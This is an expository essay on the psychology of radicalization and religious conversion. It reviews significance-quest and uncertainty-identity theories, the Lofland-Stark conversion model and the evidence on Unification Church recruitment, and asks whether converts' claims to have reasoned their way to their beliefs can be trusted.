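# The Psychology of Radicalization and Ideological Conversion as Reflection Gone Wrong

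## What radicalization, conversion and idealized reflection are

Radicalization is a change in beliefs, feelings or behaviour that increasingly justifies conflict or violence for a group or cause. Conversion means adopting a new worldview and a new identity built on it. A person can go through one without the other. Most religious converts never come to favour violence, and some people drift into violent groups without much of a worldview. People who go through both often say that they reasoned their way to their new beliefs, and they stand by them.

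Converts describe the change as learning. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) draws on a year and a half of participant observation in an American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. The converts' stories followed a formula that the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann had already noted: "then I thought ... now I know". A 29-year-old man said that after thirteen months of chanting he could finally see the true state of his earlier life.

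A person who has reflected well gives much the same report. Someone who drops a prejudice after years of reading and argument will say that she learned new things, thought hard about them, and now sees that she was wrong. Like the convert, she endorses the change, so a listener cannot tell good reflection from bad from their reports alone.

That is awkward for a family of ideas in moral philosophy. An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving a person's information and reflection. The usual method is to take a person as she is, supply the relevant facts, remove her errors of reasoning, give her time, and ask what she would then value. Defenders treat the resulting values as authoritative over her present wishes, on the grounds that they no longer rest on ignorance or haste. Some versions concern one person's good, and others that of a whole society or species. The latter include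 coherent extrapolated volition (Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer) and the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before taking irreversible steps. In every version, defenders trust the resulting values because of the process that produced them. Radicalized people say the same of their own values, so it matters what their process actually involved.

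### The terms and the disputes about them

Researchers have no agreed definition of radicalization. In *The trouble with radicalization*, Neumann (2013) shows that even the simplest definition, the process by which people become extremists, is ambiguous, because "extremism" can mean either a set of ideas or a way of pursuing them. Canada's federal police defined radicalization as a movement from mainstream beliefs to extremist views. The British government's 2009 definition extended from supporting terrorism to joining a terrorist group. Sedgwick (2010), in *The Concept of Radicalization as a Source of Confusion*, adds that officials use the word in debates about security, integration and foreign policy, with a different agenda in each.

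What counts as radical also depends on the mainstream. Free speech is a radical principle in North Korea, as Neumann points out, and mobs once attacked American abolitionists for views that nearly everyone now holds. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko partly avoid this problem by tying radicalization to justifying violence between groups and sacrificing for one's own, whatever the majority thinks. Their definition does not settle whether the cause is good.

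Violent extremism is the acceptance or use of violence to reach a political, religious or social goal. Definitions differ on whether acceptance alone is enough. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024), a meta-analysis that found only modest links between the two, includes people who merely approve of violence. The FBI and US Department of Homeland Security definition it quotes requires unlawful and dangerous acts. A survey respondent who says bombings are sometimes justified is therefore an extremist under the first definition but not the second.

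For conversion, the standard idea is radical change, and Snow and Machalek object that nobody had said how much change, or change in what. Their answer is the "universe of discourse", the broad framework of meanings through which people interpret their experience. They then look for its replacement in how converts talk, and propose four marks:

- Converts rebuild their biographies, so that the old life becomes a mistake.
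- They explain everything by one scheme of causes. Arthur Koestler wrote that after his conversion to communism there was an answer to every question.
- They refuse comparisons between their own belief and others. When a recruit likened the movement's recruiting to Christian witnessing, a convert of several years protested that the two were not the same.
- They act as converts everywhere, at work and at home as much as in the meeting hall.

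Good reflection would often produce the first of these marks, since anyone who corrects an error sees the past differently. It is less likely to produce the single scheme or the refusal of comparison, so those two are more useful as warning signs. However, Snow and Machalek offered the marks as a description of converts, not as a test of how well anyone had reasoned.

A high-control group, or "cult" in everyday language, regulates its members' contacts, information and daily life. The definition depends on what the group does, not on its doctrine, so an underground political cell can qualify as easily as a religious commune. As Snow and Machalek insist, belonging to such a group does not make a person a convert. They also found little scientific basis for the popular belief that brainwashed members can be recognized by a glassy stare.

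Fanaticism combines certainty about a sacred cause with hostility to those who reject it and readiness to override other values for it. People hold a value sacred when they refuse to trade it for material goods. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this definition of fanaticism. Katsafanas (2024), in *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, finds common ground in extreme commitment, rigid certainty, and willingness to impose sacrifices on oneself and others. Quassim Cassam adds that the fanatic's ideals must be perverted. Heather Battaly has a broader account that counts any obsessive pursuit, including following a baseball team.

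The test case is the American abolitionist John Brown. In 1856 he and his sons hacked five supporters of slavery to death, and three years later he led an armed raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry. Cassam's definition would not count him as a fanatic, simply because his cause was just. Katsafanas thinks this is arbitrary, since a man with the same psychology and a worse cause would count as one. He places the fault in the person's psychology and uses "devotion" for strong commitment without the fault. If he is right, one could recognize a fanatic before settling whether the cause is good. The hostility in the definition comes from a related account. *Fear fanaticism and fragile identities* (2023) describes devotion to a sacred value that requires universal recognition, together with antagonism towards people who dissent from it.

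Tanesini, also a philosopher, argues that fanatics choose their values because of emotion or someone else's moral testimony, not by reflecting. If she is right, a fanatic's claim to have thought it through is false. But she is describing what fanaticism is, and we would need evidence to know how many actual extremists fit that description.

### Radical opinion and radical action

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, argue that the word "radicalization" covers two psychologically different things, radical opinion and radical action, and they describe each with its own pyramid. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about the cause. Above them are sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, then people who do justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The action pyramid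 rises from people who do nothing, through activists who keep within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists, who attack civilians. People skip levels in both directions, and a person's place in one pyramid does not determine their place in the other.

The main support for the model is the estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko derive it by comparing polls with a rough count of offenders. In surveys now more than ten years old, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, while jihadist actors numbered perhaps in the hundreds. The 99 percent figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and nobody has measured it by following radicals over time.

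Several things keep the other 99 percent from acting. Attitudes predict behaviour poorly, especially extreme behaviour. In one survey that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, about 45 percent of college students reported suicidal thoughts, while only 5 percent ever attempt suicide. Violence also requires means and opportunity. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself in an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, had preached jihad on the internet for months but took no violent action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. Most believers are also influenced by ordinary social and personal concerns. Schuurman and Taylor (2018), in *Reconsidering Radicalization*, describe the fanatic as someone whose ideology has crowded these out. They think violence is more likely when the ideology is militant, when the believer expects an imminent apocalypse, and when nobody around them is in a position to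 argue back.

Radical opinions can raise the risk of violence even if 99 percent of the people who hold them never act. Take McCauley and Moskalenko's numbers and suppose that a million adults included 500 violent actors, all from the 50,000 who justified violence. Holding that opinion would then carry twenty times the average risk (1 in 100 against 1 in 2,000), yet 99 percent of those who held it would never act. McCauley and Moskalenko's observation that many people join in violence without radical ideas is stronger evidence against opinion as the main cause. The motives listed in *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) include personal grievance and love for friends or relatives who are already radical.

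Schuurman and Taylor show both patterns within one network, the Hofstadgroup, a loose circle of about 40 Dutch jihadists. Mohammed Bouyeri began what he called a search for truth after a prison sentence and his mother's death. He became convinced that killing blasphemers was his personal duty, and then, in November 2004, he murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh. Another member, who is not named, had failed to find an internship and used his free time to go to the mosque more often. A man he met there put him in touch with the group. He stayed because he liked the company and adopted its doctrine only gradually. By the time he was arrested on terrorism charges, he held much the same creed as Bouyeri, and someone who met them only then would have had little reason to guess that they had reached it so differently.

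### The main explanations

Six explanations of such histories recur in the literature:

- People go to extremes because they need to matter, or need certainty, and a movement offers it.
- They join friends, relatives or lovers, and the beliefs come later.
- The ideas themselves persuade them.
- They commit themselves by what they do, and then come to believe what would justify it.
- They reason much as everyone else does, from evidence that their surroundings have distorted.
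- Some people think rigidly, and extreme beliefs suit them.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same convert, but they differ over how much of his own account of his conversion to accept. If ideas persuaded him, or if he reasoned soundly from bad evidence, he did reason his way into his new beliefs, but if friendship or commitment came first, he did much of the thinking afterwards.

### How researchers gather the evidence

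Interviews with former members are the richest source and the easiest to misread. They can show the order of events and what the person felt at the time, which no arrest record contains. But hindsight shapes these accounts. Snow and Machalek argue that converts cannot recall their past without distortion, because they now interpret it through their new framework. Max Heirich, another sociologist of the period, suspected that the converts he studied exaggerated their earlier sins to make the change more impressive. They need not be lying. Someone who has since left has usually changed frameworks again, and may exaggerate how much the group manipulated them. Schuurman and Taylor add that members may learn to give ideological reasons only after they have joined. Researchers also hear from those who survived, left and were willing to talk, and these people may differ from those who stayed. For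 the Hofstadgroup, Schuurman could check interviews against police files, which few studies can do.

Biographical databases collect court records and news reports on many offenders. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman compiled one on 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that ties of family and friendship were central to how they had joined. Such records document ages, jobs, acquaintances and dates well, but they reveal little about states of mind and leave out people whom neither the police nor the press noticed.

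Attitude surveys measure how common an opinion is and what it correlates with. In one such survey, McCauley and Moskalenko asked separately about willingness to take legal and illegal action for a group. They found that the two were distinct dimensions, so a committed activist is not necessarily on the way to becoming a radical. Because hardly any respondents will ever commit violence, surveys provide evidence about opinions and stated intentions rather than violent behavior.

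Of these methods, only laboratory proxies can isolate a cause, because the experimenter decides who receives the treatment. In research that McCauley and Moskalenko describe, Iranian students who were prompted to think about their own death expressed more support for martyrdom missions against the United States. The research measured stated support, which is far from carrying out a bombing.

### The base-rate problem

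Violence is so rare that even a real cause predicts very little. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 people without a certain trait acts violently, and that the trait triples the risk to 3 in 100,000. In a country of ten million adults where one in ten has the trait, the million who have it would produce 30 attackers and the nine million who lack it would produce 90. A researcher who examined all 120 attackers would find the trait in a quarter of them, two and a half times its share of the population, and could fairly call it a risk factor. Police who watched everyone with the trait would have to watch a million people to find 30 attackers, and would miss the other 90.

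Studies that look only at attackers also cannot show whether a common feature of the group is more common there than elsewhere. McCauley and Moskalenko point to a rare exception, in which Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King (2010) compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same countries. Many people in both groups had gone through an identity crisis, and both groups distrusted their governments, so these features did not distinguish the terrorists. The terrorists stood out for their loathing of Western society and their simpler, shallower conception of Islam. The radicals were more likely to have attended university, held a job and joined political protests.

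Even this contrast calls for caution, because the researchers profiled the terrorists from court records and news reports but interviewed 20 of the 28 radicals at length. A man's religion may well look shallower in a news report than in a long interview. Both groups also already held radical opinions. To learn how people form such opinions, researchers would need a third group of people from similar backgrounds who encountered the same ideas and rejected them.

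## The view that a need for significance or certainty drives people to extremes

Two men can hear the same sermon and only one of them be persuaded. One explanation is that he needed something the sermon offered. He may need a cause that would make him a hero because he has lost his job and the respect of his friends, or a group that will tell him who he is because he no longer knows. Psychologists have built a separate theory around each need. In both theories, the need comes first and affects which arguments a person finds convincing.

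### Significance quest theory

In *Significance-Quest Theory*, Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022) start from what they consider a universal desire to matter and to have the respect of people whose opinion one values. They distinguish this desire from self-esteem. A civil rights leader in the 1960s could think well of himself while much of his country refused him respect, and they suspect that this gap between self-esteem and respect from others moves people to join social movements more than low self-esteem does.

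Nobody pursues significance all the time, so something has to activate the need. Losses such as humiliation, rejection or failure can activate it, and so can the prospect of gaining significance. For example, in one experiment that Kruglanski and colleagues describe, people who had just written about a personal hero reported a stronger wish to be significant than a control group did.

An activated need takes its direction from a narrative, meaning the stories and norms by which a community connects actions with its values. A person might learn from it that people earn respect by making money, by caring for the sick or by killing the enemies of the faith. He then needs a network, the people whose respect he wants, who confirm that the narrative is true and honour those who live up to it. Its members also tend to reject anyone who strays from the consensus. Researchers often call this the 3N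 model, after need, narrative and network.

The last step explains why someone would go to extremes for respect when most people who want it do not. Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, argues that all extremism comes from motivational imbalance, in which one need grows so dominant that it inhibits the others. Ordinarily a person's wish for glory competes with his wish to stay alive and see his children. When the wish for glory becomes dominant, the others stop restraining him. Other animals also go through such states briefly, but in humans a narrative and a network can sustain the imbalance for a long time.

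Marwan Abu Abeida, a 20-year-old Iraqi insurgent, illustrates the sequence. After months as a regular fighter, he volunteered to become a suicide bomber. In 2005 he told a *Time* correspondent that the day he learned he had made the list was the happiest of his life.

The theory does not tie the need to violence. In another experiment, the researchers kept some Dutch adults from reaching a goal and then asked participants about volunteering to help refugees. Frustrated participants whose friends and family valued volunteering were the most willing to do it.

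### Uncertainty-identity theory

Hogg (2014) begins with a different discomfort, doubt about who one is and how one should behave. People can enjoy uncertainty when they feel able to resolve it, but otherwise it makes them anxious, most of all when it is about themselves.

Joining a group relieves this doubt by giving people an identity and a guide to behavior. People have a rough picture of what the members of any group are like and how they differ from outsiders. When someone classes herself as a member, she uses that picture to understand who she is and how to act, and the other members confirm it by treating her accordingly. Some groups relieve doubt better than others; a choir, for example, gives its members little guidance on how to live. Hogg expects people in doubt to prefer groups with clear boundaries, shared goals and a common fate. The most effective may be those he calls "totalist",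 which have a rigid structure, directive leaders, an ideology that covers everything and no tolerance for dissent. These features make the group useful to someone in acute doubt, though most people would find them repellent.

Laboratory work supports the basic mechanism. In several experiments, researchers sorted strangers into nearly meaningless groups, and participants favoured their own group only if they were uncertain at the time, for instance because they had just guessed wildly at the number of objects in a picture. Hogg also reports a study in which employees ordinarily preferred a less autocratic leader, but those who felt unsure of themselves preferred a more autocratic one.

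The experiment closest to radicalization is reported in *The solace of radicalism* (Hogg, Meehan and Farquharson, 2010). According to Scientific American, the researchers raised doubt in a group of college students by having them write down several things they felt uncertain about, then asked about responses to a rise in tuition fees. Students usually prefer moderate measures such as meetings and leaflets, but the uncertain students lost that preference and became more willing to support vigorous protest and a blockade of the campus. They also identified more strongly with the radical student group. Because the students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that doubt can cause such a shift. But blockading a campus over fees is a familiar form of student politics, and Hogg says the theory needs more studies of terrorism and violent gangs.

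Having other social identities may protect some people from being drawn to extreme groups. In two small experiments, with 90 and 87 participants, Grant and Hogg (2012), in *Self-uncertainty, social identity prominence and group identification*, found that people who felt uncertain about themselves identified most strongly with a group when that identity was distinct from their others, or when they had few others. If this holds outside the laboratory, a high-control group that separates members from their families and jobs also removes the identities that would have made them less dependent on it.

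Kruglanski and colleagues treat self-doubt as a form of lost significance, which would make Hogg's theory a special case of theirs. But Hogg found that people, who normally distance themselves from low-status groups, identified strongly with them when uncertain. This fits badly with a need for significance, because a low-status group is a poor source of public respect, though it can still give its members a sense of who they are. Kruglanski and colleagues could answer that respect inside the group is enough. Even so, only significance quest theory gives a motive for joining to a man who is sure of himself and hears a promise of glory.

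### What a need does to reasoning

Someone with an activated need can still read, argue and weigh reasons, but the need changes when he stops and what he leaves out. If he inquires to end a doubt about himself, he has reason to stop once the doubt lifts, and a simple creed that explains everything will lift it sooner than a qualified view that fits the evidence better. (The need for closure, a general wish for firm answers, is a related trait.) If he wants significance, and that need has suppressed his other concerns, he gives little weight to considerations that would stop most people, such as the victims or his own family. His reasoning may be valid at every step and still go wrong because it leaves out so much.

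In one experiment, American students recalled a time when someone had humiliated them. Democrats then endorsed extreme Democratic values more strongly than a control group did, and Republicans did the same with extreme Republican values. A memory of humiliation is not evidence for either platform, and because the two sides moved in opposite directions, they cannot both have moved closer to the truth. Similarly, Ian McGregor and Denise Marigold found that making people doubt themselves raised their conviction about social issues.

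Pontus Leander and others went further and varied what participants were told the network believed. They thwarted some American adults in a task and not others, then had everyone read about the Syrian civil war and a possible American intervention. Half read that college-educated Americans mostly opposed intervening, and half read that they mostly supported it. The frustrated participants moved towards the view they had read about, becoming more anti-war in the first group and more pro-war in the second. A participant might well have defended the resulting opinion as his own, although reading the other version would probably have pushed him the other way.

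Evidence also suggests that meeting the need helps. Kruglanski and colleagues review research on self-affirmation, in which people whose self-image is under threat affirm a value that matters to them. They typically become less defensive and more open to the information that challenges them.

These experiments used mild setbacks and mostly measured answers to questions, so they cannot show how much a need distorts thinking over years. A belief is also not false just because a need contributed to it. Kruglanski and colleagues include the suffragettes among people who had too little social worth, and the suffragettes were right. The experiments do give reason to doubt that a convert's confidence reflects the strength of his reasons.

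### Violent and non-violent extremists in the United States

Most of this evidence concerns attitudes, but Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016) studied conduct in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*. They asked whether loss of significance distinguished violent extremists from nonviolent ones, using a database of 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States. Most belonged to the far left, the far right or radical Islamist movements. Coders worked from court documents, news reports and other published sources. Sixty-two percent of the people had taken part in violence such as murder, assault or armed robbery, and the others had committed offences like money laundering or tax fraud for the cause.

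One index measured failure at work, using employment, work history and social class, and another measure covered trouble in romantic relationships and friendships. The odds of violence were 4.32 times as high for people at the top of the work index as for those at the bottom (95 percent confidence interval 1.85 to 10.09). They were 2.45 times as high for people with trouble in both romance and friendship as for those with trouble in neither. Both associations held after controlling for age, education, criminal record and radical friends, with odds ratios of 2.81 for work and 3.45 for relationships.

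The figure of 4.32 compares two extreme cases, someone of high social class in regular work and someone of low class who has long been unemployed. It is also an odds ratio, which sounds larger than the corresponding change in probability. In the simplest model, about 48 percent of extremists with no losses in work or relationships would be violent, compared with about 80 percent of those with the greatest work losses and none in relationships.

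For the five measures in the main analysis, between 55 and 76 percent of the values were missing, and Jasko and colleagues filled the gaps by statistical imputation. The results held when they instead treated every missing value as the absence of a problem. But they dropped six other measures of loss because more than 80 percent of the values were missing. Two of those, a fall in social standing and expulsion from a group, are among the closest to what the theory means by lost significance. In the 200 or so cases with information, neither was significantly associated with violence.

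The comparison group is also a problem, because laundering money or evading tax is easier for someone with a job and some money. Unemployment might therefore be associated with violence partly because it makes those other crimes harder to commit, whatever it does to a man's sense of his own worth. The database also leaves out the many unemployed and lonely people who never joined anything. Among the people in it whose employment status was known, only 12 percent were out of work at the time.

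The results on friends and relatives were mixed. Extremists whose radical friends kept to legal or non-violent activity had less than half the odds of being violent compared with those who had violent friends. Extremists with no radical friends did not differ significantly from those with violent friends. Having radical relatives made no detectable difference.

### What the reviews of the evidence found

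Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues (2024), in *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, screened 151 reports and kept 31, which contained 84 quantitative studies. Findings from 74 studies supported the theory's predictions and findings from 29 contradicted them, with some studies counted in both groups because they tested several predictions and confirmed only some. Evidence was inconsistent for the theory's best-known claim, that loss of significance goes with extremism, and for the link between radical networks and extremism. It was more consistent for the links between the quest for significance and extremism, and between narrative and extremism.

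A tally like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one. *Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024), a companion meta-analysis of 42 studies, pooled the sizes of the associations instead. All were statistically significant. Violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and with network, and weakly with need, the element that covers loss. The results varied with the measures used but not with the samples.

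Wood and Hales included studies of belonging, self-esteem, certainty and meaning as well as reputation. Across 75 samples with 30,082 participants, the overall correlation between needs and extremism was only 0.02, because two opposite results cancelled out. In studies that measured how much people *wanted* something, such as respect or acceptance, the correlation with extremism was positive (r = 0.21), while in studies that measured how far people already *had* it, the correlation was negative (r = -0.09). Both results fit the theories, since people who wanted more and people who had less were both somewhat more extreme.

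Neither correlation is large. Squaring them shows that desire accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in extremism and satisfaction for less than 1 percent. Results also varied widely between populations. For desire, Wood and Hales estimate that the true correlation in a new population could be anywhere from -0.25 to 0.59. The need for reputation, which is the closest to the need for significance, followed the general pattern in an exploratory analysis. The result for certainty is less clear because they grouped it with closure and meaning under self-actualization, which had no statistically significant overall association with extremism.

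Greater need was associated with more extremism in studies of Islamists (r = 0.19) and with less in studies of the far left (r = -0.21). These figures combine measures of wanting significance or certainty with measures of having it, so the contrast may partly reflect which measure researchers used for each movement. Only three studies clearly measured far-right extremism. Of the 248 correlations in the meta-analysis, only two concerned behaviour, in both cases the number of people killed.

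### Why wanting significance predicts more than having lost it

The theory itself partly explains why extremism correlates more weakly with loss than with the desire for significance. Loss is only one source of that desire, and a young man who has never been seriously humiliated may still want to be a martyr. Loss is also a less direct cause of extremism. Some people who lose their jobs find new ones, some give up, and only some become hungry for respect. If loss affects extremism only through the desire it arouses, the correlation between loss and extremism would be the correlation between loss and desire multiplied by the correlation between desire and extremism. With a correlation of 0.21 between desire and extremism, a correlation of 0.43 between loss and desire would give 0.09 between loss and extremism, the size that Wood and Hales found for unmet needs.

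A less favourable explanation is that researchers measure the quest for significance and extremism in much the same way, by asking people what they want and what they would do for it. One scale of the quest includes the statement "I wish other people thought I were significant". People who score higher on this scale also tend to be more ambitious and more narcissistic, both about themselves and about their group. An ambitious person may claim on any questionnaire to be ready for great sacrifices. Da Silva and colleagues' finding that results depended on the choice of measure gives this suspicion some support.

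The need for significance may also be partly a result of radicalization. In a Polish campaign against logging, activists who camped in the forest or chained themselves to machinery reported a greater gain in significance than those who only demonstrated or gave money. People who discover that radical action makes them feel important may come to want more of that feeling. Researchers cannot separate cause from effect with surveys taken at a single moment.

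### Whether a universal need can explain a rare outcome

Everyone wants to matter and nearly everyone has been humiliated at some point, but very few people become terrorists, so these factors alone cannot explain why some do.

Kruglanski and his collaborators accept this, but reply that the need is not activated in everyone who has it. Its strength varies between people, and even a strongly activated need leads to violence only where a narrative recommends violence and a network approves of it. Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019) report in *Social Context Moderates the Effects of Quest for Significance on Violent Extremism* that the effect of the quest depends on the social context. The logic is sound, because three conditions that are not extraordinary can rarely occur together. If one person in ten had a strongly activated need, one in a hundred of those came to believe a violent narrative,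 and one in a hundred of these had a network that backed it, all three conditions would be met in one person in 100,000.

This reply limits how much the need can explain, though. In that example, the need separates one person in ten from the rest, and the narrative and the network account for nearly all of the remaining selection. Oxygen is necessary for every house fire, but it doesn't explain why a particular house burned. The need may explain why a recruit puts so much energy into his cause, but the ideas and people around him must explain why that cause was jihad rather than medicine.

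The concept is also too broad. Ellenberg's dissertation *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization* (2025), which Kruglanski supervised, treats fear of death, self-doubt, political oppression, the wish for romance and the wish to help innocent people as expressions of the need for significance. With a list that long, it is hard to think of a recruit whose motives would count against the theory.

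Ellenberg set out to find when people follow a narrative and when they follow a network. In four experiments, she gave participants an argument, based on their own values, for either voting in the 2024 American election or boycotting it, and told them that a community which shared their cause favoured the opposite. She expected that ambitious people and those who trusted their own judgement would side with the argument, and that people would follow a community more readily if it was large or prestigious. The results supported none of these predictions. Four further studies with different designs failed as well, and she reports all eight failures.

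She then used exploratory analyses of the same 1,540 participants to revise the model. In the new version, the need for significance is dominant, and narrative and network merge into one "socio-ideology", a narrative shared by the people whose respect a person wants. She argues that a narrative has authority only if other people affirm it, and that a network needs a shared narrative to have influence. She also proposes that a stronger need widens the range of ideologies a person will consider, even to ones that contradict each other. Her evidence is that more ambitious participants rated themselves more likely both to vote and to boycott. If the effect is real, it weakens a convert's claim that the truth of a creed drew him to it, since two incompatible creeds cannot both be true. But ambitious people may give higher ratings to any action a researcher mentions. *Socioideology* (Ellenberg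 and Kruglanski, 2026) adds exploratory regressions on European survey data but leaves direct tests of the model to future research.

The revision makes the objection harder to answer, because it gives the most weight to the one element that everybody shares. It also makes the merger of network and narrative almost impossible to test. Ellenberg allows a network to be imaginary, as when the Norwegian killer Anders Breivik saw himself as one of the Knights Templar, so no extremist could lack one. When the network consists of actual people, someone can belong to it without accepting the narrative. The Hofstadgroup member who stayed for the company had friends who influenced him before he shared their beliefs.

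## The view that people join people first and adopt the beliefs later

The Hofstadgroup recruit who stayed for the company followed a sequence that the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) described in *Becoming a World-Saver*. Converts to a small religious group had grown attached to its members while they still found its doctrine doubtful or even strange. The last step, they wrote, was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". A convert of this kind may have reasoned a good deal, but he did it among people he already cared about, and they influenced which arguments he found convincing.

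### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

The group was the first American branch of the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in Korea. Its members expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark used pseudonyms for everyone, calling the missionary who had brought the doctrine to America Miss Lee. They drew on participant observation from early 1962 to mid-1963, and on interviews with converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest without joining. By mid-1963 they had counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

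Their model works like a funnel. Every American was in principle a possible recruit, each condition narrows the field, and only converts should meet all seven:

1. *Tension.* The person feels a lasting and acute gap between his life and the one he wants. Elmer, a plywood worker, longed to be a man of learning and had failed at college twice.
2. *A religious way of solving problems.* He looks for causes and cures in an unseen realm and not in psychiatry or politics. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, unable to choose.
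3. *Seekership.* Conventional churches have disappointed him, and he is searching for something better.
4. *A turning point.* He meets the group when a move, a lost job or the end of his studies has left him free to do something different.
5. *An affective bond.* He forms a tie of friendship, kinship or love with a member, or already has one.
6. *Weak outside ties.* Nobody outside the group is close enough to hold him back, or he keeps those people in the dark.
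7. *Intensive interaction.* He has daily contact with committed members.

The first six conditions produce what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. The seventh produces a total convert, who gives the group his time and money. Five of Miss Lee's early followers remained verbal converts for many months. They became total converts only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from where two of the others lived.

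Those five also show how conversion spread through friendships. Miss Lee first won over Bertha, a housewife who had recently moved to the area. Bertha spent her days with two neighbours, Minnie Mae and Alice, who converted after her. Alice's husband Merwin came next, and then Elmer, who worked with Merwin.

All 15 converts met all seven conditions, but this is a weak test of the model because Lofland and Stark had built it from the same people. They also made only modest claims about how far it would apply. Breschel's *Lofland, John* reports that Lofland later said he had meant it as an example of how to construct such a model for a particular movement. Other researchers still applied it widely, and the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society lists it as the most often cited model in research on conversion and recruitment.

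### Two tests of the model

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu, the Buddhist movement that Snow had observed. They also drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which contained enough information on how people had joined. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including those of the Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a UFO group.

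| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu (Snow and Phillips) | Groups that clearly fit, out of ten (Greil and Rudy) |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Common in testimonies, but perhaps discovered afterwards | 7 |
| Religious way of solving problems | 22 percent | 6 |
| Seekership | About 22 percent | 6 |
| Turning point | 72 percent had a possible one | 5 |
| Bond with a member | 82 percent had one before joining | 8 |
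| Weak outside ties | Not necessary | 6 |
| Intensive interaction | Necessary | 9 |

The evidence that tension and turning points lead to conversion is weaker than the numbers suggest, because it depends on what converts remember. Nichiren Shoshu members named an average of about three personal problems from before they joined, but some said they had not noticed these problems at the time. One man had thought he was "pretty cool" and realized only through chanting that he had been a loser. Members had also lost jobs and got divorced, but when they spoke of the turning point in their lives, they usually meant a moment inside the movement, such as a convention where their faith became real.

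Weak outside ties mattered in some groups and not in others. Nichiren Shoshu members lived at home and regarded everyone they knew as a future convert, so the movement encouraged them to look after their friendships. Greil and Rudy found that members cut outside ties mainly in groups that the public stigmatized and that required them to give up their former jobs and family roles. A recruit to such a group has to hold on to a belief that most of the people he knows would ridicule, and this is easier if he no longer sees them.

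Only bonds and intensive interaction passed both tests, and Greil and Rudy concluded that these two alone were indispensable. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. They write that intensive interaction was important in all ten groups, yet their own tabulation records no evidence about it for the Mormons. They also counted the UFO group because it demanded complete commitment, although it did not encourage its members to mix. The same two groups are the exceptions on bonds, and Greil and Rudy doubt that either case was a conversion. They may be right, since the study of Mormons measured only a change of membership and the UFO group's recruits already believed most of what it taught. But if they exclude every case without a bond, no case could count against the claim that conversion needs one.

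The 82 percent figure has a different problem. Nichiren Shoshu told its members to recruit the people around them, so many recruits would have been friends and relatives regardless of what persuaded them to join. Strangers recruited the other 18 percent off the street. Snow and Phillips say that the ones Snow knew formed a bond before they converted, which supports the theory better than the percentage does.

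### Workshops and the charge of brainwashing

The sociologist Eileen Barker recounts in *The Unification Church* (2018) that in the 1970s many parents could not understand how their children could give up promising careers to join the church, raise funds all day and marry near-strangers. Their simpler explanation was that the church used mind control techniques that were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

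Most people who went through the church's workshops didn't join, which suggests that the techniques were not that powerful. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, Galanter (1980) studied people who attended the church's 21-day workshop sequences. He found that 71 percent left after the first two days and only 9 percent of the original participants joined. Of those who chose to stay past the first weekend, about two in three eventually went home.

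Barker found much the same in Britain. According to The Spectator (1984), 10 percent of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Her research included questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend, according to BRIN, an archive of British data on religion.

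The way Barker gained access to the church is a reason for some caution. Barker (2011) recalls that a member invited her to study it because he was worried that another sociologist had relied on the media and a disaffected former member. The church may have hoped for a friendlier account. But the Social Science Research Council, a British public funder, sponsored the survey, and Barker's 10 percent is very close to the 9 percent Galanter found in a separate study.

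These numbers rule out an irresistible technique, but they don't show that the few who joined chose freely, because a method can fail with nine people in ten and still overpower the tenth. Workshop hosts put pressure on guests by never leaving them alone and by showering them with compliments. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. The early American members also used deception. Lofland and Stark report that they found most of their recruits by posing as fellow seekers at other religious gatherings.

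Galanter's comparison of joiners with late dropouts is the best evidence on why some people joined and others left. The two groups accepted the church's creed to the same degree and felt equally close to its members, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church. So the people who left had not seen through the doctrine any better than the people who stayed.

The figures are consistent with the view that isolated people are the easiest to brainwash, but they can also be explained without any special psychological process. People take on the outlook of a new profession or a new family by spending time with its members, and Greil and Rudy argue that conversion works in the same way. The setting is unusual because a group that much of the public dislikes has more reason to keep critics away. "Brainwashing" is therefore a misleading description of how most people joined. It is fair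 to say that the church misled some recruits and pressured many, and that those with few close ties elsewhere were the least protected.

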